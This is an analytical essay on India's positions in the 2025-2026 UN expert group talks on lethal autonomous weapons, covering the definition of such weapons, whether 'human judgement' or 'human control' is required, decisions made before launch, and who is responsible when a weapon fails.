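In den Bosch settled the matter on 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report. He put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, "including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript. The definition does not depend on a system's designed purpose or primary function, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals to make it do so. His remark about the manner of engagement suggests that the reference to lethal force stayed in the definition.

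A system falls outside this definition when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. It is covered when they specify only a class of targets and the system selects which members of that class to attack. India had called this distinction "fundamentally sound", although it found the wording too complicated.

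The same weapon can therefore be covered in one operation and not in another. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, describes a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military classes it as semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at an identified tank, but as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find one. The 2026 elements would make much the same distinction.

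Of the four hypothetical weapons, the scope includes the munition that hunts for people and the one that hunts for vehicles, but still excludes the loitering munition whose operator approves each strike. Pakistan described a weapon sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long time, as the "paradigm case" for the talks, but India's condition about humans would probably have excluded it.

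The definition probably covers the air-defence gun if it picks out missiles by itself, because the person watching has then not determined its specific targets. Czechia had warned against automatically including defensive systems that must react very quickly. Norway saw no harm in including them, because they raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control and the definition creates no obligations. Governments that own such guns have more reason to worry, since later rules could attach obligations to everything the definition covers.

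Delegations also disagreed about whether a munition is autonomous if an operator chooses its target long before the attack. Brazil observed that a munition might search for its assigned target for hours or even days while circumstances changed, and proposed counting it as autonomous unless the operator also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Singapore objected that nobody can specify the exact moment of impact even for today's missiles and torpedoes, and Britain preferred to mention only the circumstances. Under India's 2025 definition, the munition would have been exempt if an operator had chosen its target, however long it searched.

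The outcome on development was closer to India's position. A paragraph in the December draft called for states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regretted its removal.

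He did not name the delegations that had objected, so the deletion cannot be attributed to India. According to the United Nations transcript, India did ask that afternoon for "the right modal verbs", so that the text would not prejudge the nature of the instrument, and for more discussion of the measures to reduce risk. Those measures survived in some form. In den Bosch later told the states preparing the Review Conference that the adopted elements included measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, so the text also covers stages before a weapon is used.

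## Human judgement or human control

People build an autonomous weapon, plan its mission and switch it on, even if it then chooses targets by itself. India and its critics agree that these people must apply the law, but disagree about whether someone must still be able to affect the weapon after launch. Diplomats have mostly argued about this using the words "judgement" and "control".

### Three phrases

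Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control". No treaty defines it, but it usually means that people understand what a weapon will do, decide on each attack and can limit or stop it. Stop Killer Robots (2015) recorded that the idea became prominent at the first informal meeting in May 2014. At that meeting the director of Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, argued that IHL requires commanders to make "deliberative case by case judgements on the legality of individual attacks" (Nash, 2014, *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*). Meaningful human control therefore included judgement about each individual attack from the start.

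"Human judgement" on its own sets no such condition. An engineer exercises judgement when deciding what a weapon may recognise as a tank, and so does a staff officer when drawing the area it may search, perhaps days before the attack.

The group's chair, In den Bosch, proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. The phrase keeps both words and makes the amount of each that a weapon needs depend on the circumstances. A gun defending a warship on an empty sea would presumably need less than a munition searching a town. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, but in January 2026 it was willing to use either phrase. In September 2026, Belgium said that dropping "meaningful" had already been a concession.

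### India's position from 2015 to 2025

In April 2015 Varma told the informal meeting that there were still "wide divergences" over meaningful human control, and doubted whether anyone could distinguish between oversight, review, control and judgement, or say how they would apply to a weapon from its conception to its use. Varma neither accepted nor rejected the phrase. The subject was not always a priority for India. When Ray set out India's general views in eight points in March 2023, none concerned human control or judgement.

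In March 2025, India wanted to keep "human judgement" and delete "human control" throughout the draft, though it told the group that both terms were subjective and that it was unclear how anyone would quantify them. It argued that the group had no consensus on human control and that software can exercise control too. It also called judgement an umbrella term that already contains command, control and oversight.

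The complaint about subjectivity applies equally to "judgement" and "control", so it is no reason to prefer either. The argument that judgement already includes control is not much stronger. If so, naming control as well would be redundant but harmless, and India would have had little reason to remove it everywhere. India presumably expected other governments to read "control" as an additional duty. China later described the relationship the other way round, treating judgement as part of human control.

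In its working paper that May, India called human judgement and oversight "essential" in the use of LAWS. It allowed their form and timing to vary with the weapon and the operation, as the 2019 Guiding Principle on human-machine interaction does. India did not want to require human control, but it used the idea to explain what an autonomous weapon is, linking a weapon's autonomy to "the degree of human oversight and control".

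India gave its fullest statement on the subject on 2 September 2025, when it told the group that it was "not entirely opposed" to the chair's compromise phrase (India, 2025). But in India's view, the phrase did not imply that people must stay involved while the system operates, and decisions made during design, programming and mission planning should be enough to satisfy it.

India also objected to how the chair had assembled the phrase. The group had called human judgement essential in its 2019 report and used the word "control" in its 2023 report, but it had agreed to these terms "separately, without linking one with the other". The reference to context came from the Guiding Principle. India warned that "clubbing" these elements together could lead governments to read new duties into the phrase, affecting how they design, deploy or use weapons. A year later, Israel expressed the same worry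 more directly, saying that presenting judgement and control as a single concept "strongly invites" people to think of ongoing control over the system.

India is right about the drafting history, but a group that agreed on two words in separate reports may later agree to join them. It would have little reason to keep meeting if it could only repeat language it had already agreed on. India made a stronger point when it asked which features of the environment, mission, target and weapon should count as "context". Without an answer, a government could justify almost any level of human involvement. Sri Lanka later raised a similar concern from the other side of the debate, warning that armed forces could invoke the operational context to lower the standard.

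India finally asked the chair, if he kept the phrase, to move it to the section on obligations, where the December 2025 draft had it. The request was slightly odd because India had doubts about the phrase, and an obligation normally carries more weight than a general observation. India may have thought that specific measures beside the phrase would limit its meaning.

### Decisions made before launch

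Suppose a planner checks that only the army uses a road, then sends a munition to spend six hours searching it for military trucks. Three hours later, the army lends some of its trucks to evacuate a village. The engineers, programmers and planner may all have done their work well, but none of them knew about the evacuation, and the trucks still look like targets.

This is the main objection to India's view, and several states raised it in the group's final session. The chair's draft then allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Norway replied that a decision before activation would sometimes but not always be enough. It cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which in its view requires people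 to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Lawyers widely regard the duty as customary law, which would also bind India.

Pakistan feared that a government could count an honest forecast as compliance, however little power it had kept over the weapon. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A diligent commander who cannot recall the munition has shown care but lacks capacity. Sri Lanka went further and called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" that would reduce human control to programming before the mission.

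The ICRC's position is in some ways close to India's. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Design and planning can contribute a lot to this. But the ICRC treated limits on targets, duration and area as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying from case to case.

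Some delegations defended early decisions on practical grounds. Singapore pointed out that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which no person can call off the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's software might still abort it. These are good arguments against requiring a person to supervise every moment, but Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC did not ask for that, and Norway expressly ruled out reading its proposed text as such a requirement.

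The main difficulty is how much a weapon may do between the last human decision and the last strike. If the munition searches the road for ten minutes, the planner's information will probably still be accurate, but after six hours it may be useless. Tight limits make India's view much easier to defend because the situation at the time of the strike is more likely to resemble the one that people judged.

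India weakened its own case in March 2025 by describing limits on targets, duration, area and scale as some options among many, to be applied only "where appropriate and feasible". It supported limiting targets to legitimate military objectives, but the law already requires that. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC later wanted the text to mention the number of engagements too. Norway said that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks would be a practical way to keep a weapon's behaviour in line with its commander's intentions. Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on engagements from the draft.

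### "Control and human judgment" in the 2026 elements

India continued to use the term "human judgement" in 2026. On 24 February India (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN negotiating forum in Geneva, that "human judgement and oversight" were essential when armed forces use AI. It was more specific about nuclear weapons, saying that humans would decide whether to use them. At a UN meeting on military AI in June, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, called for human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle", NDTV reported.

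By then the United States had become the more prominent opponent of "human control". At the group's March session it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In September the chair tried changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment".

The word order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement. Britain, Israel, Australia and Japan supported the change, and Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. Pakistan objected that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself, although people choose the area, the duration and the targets. The new order fits India's earlier remark that software can exercise control, but too many others supported it to credit India alone.

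The group adopted the new order, with an explanation. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the states preparing the Review Conference that the elements require control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The elements also specify how people exercise both and list relevant measures. Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and France noted that the text reaffirms that humans exercise it.

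This leaves room for India's view that people can do their part before launch. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript of that meeting. But the elements do describe control as necessary, which India had opposed in March 2025. The week after the adoption, India praised the elements as a whole and did not comment on this part.

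Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying judgement and control. The lost guidance seems to have included a provision, found in drafts from that week, that a system must not substantially change its mission parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, but France later listed this provision among the missing elements. The omission directly affects India's argument, because a planner's judgement can hardly govern an attack if the weapon may alter the plan.

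The United States credited India with observing that there could be various ways to abort an attack, and used the point to propose measures for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement where feasible. Some of the ways India had in mind probably would not require a human to act at the time, since its 2025 working paper recommended automatic deactivation.

### Who is responsible

India defines LAWS as weapons with no human in or on the loop, so any human judgement about such a weapon must come before it starts looking for a target. India is consistent on this point. Requiring continuous human involvement would in effect ban every weapon India calls a LAWS.

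"Oversight" fits the definition less well. In ordinary usage, someone who oversees a weapon while it operates is on the loop. India could mean oversight of testing, training and planning, as its references to different stages suggest. If so, India is promising less with the phrase "human judgement and oversight in the use of LAWS" than most readers would assume.

A larger problem is deciding whom to blame. India's 2025 working paper places "ultimate responsibility" for the use of LAWS on "the human operator/user". Singh added in June 2026 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Yet if decisions made during design and planning can supply the necessary judgement, engineers and planners may have made the most important choices. Sri Lanka pointed out that criminal liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge. A soldier who launches an approved weapon without knowing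 that it mistakes ambulances for army trucks may have neither. Stop Killer Robots (2026) concluded in March that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control.

India could reasonably reply that launching a weapon at a particular place and time is also a decision, and usually the last one a person makes, although it did not argue this in its 2025 statements. A gunner doesn't design a missile's guidance system either, but can still be at fault for firing the missile where civilians are likely to be. On this view, the operator is responsible for choosing to rely on other people's work, and should not launch a weapon without knowing how well it performs. "Ultimate" also need not mean "sole", since the commander who ordered the attack is a user too, and courts could still punish an engineer who hid bad test results.

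This reply works only if operators receive proper training and reliable test results, and India wanted to keep both safeguards voluntary. It also offers little to victims when everyone acted carefully and the weapon still failed. In that case, there may be no individual who committed a crime, and any remaining claim would be against the state, which international law can hold responsible without a criminal conviction.

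India wanted to leave states' responsibility for wrongful acts to other forums. It argued in the working paper that discussions of the subject were still evolving elsewhere and that the group should not prejudge them. The UN General Assembly has debated for years whether to turn a set of articles on state responsibility into a treaty. But the basic rule that a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces dates back at least to the Hague Convention of 1907. The group could restate that rule without prejudging the debate, as it had in effect done in 2017.

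India applied its objection inconsistently. In the next paragraph of the same paper, it asked that the accountability of governments for "aiding and abetting terrorism" be addressed, which is also a question of state responsibility. That question matters to India, which accuses Pakistan of sponsoring attacks on its territory. If the group can discuss a government's responsibility for arming terrorists, it can also discuss cases where a government's own weapon kills the wrong people.
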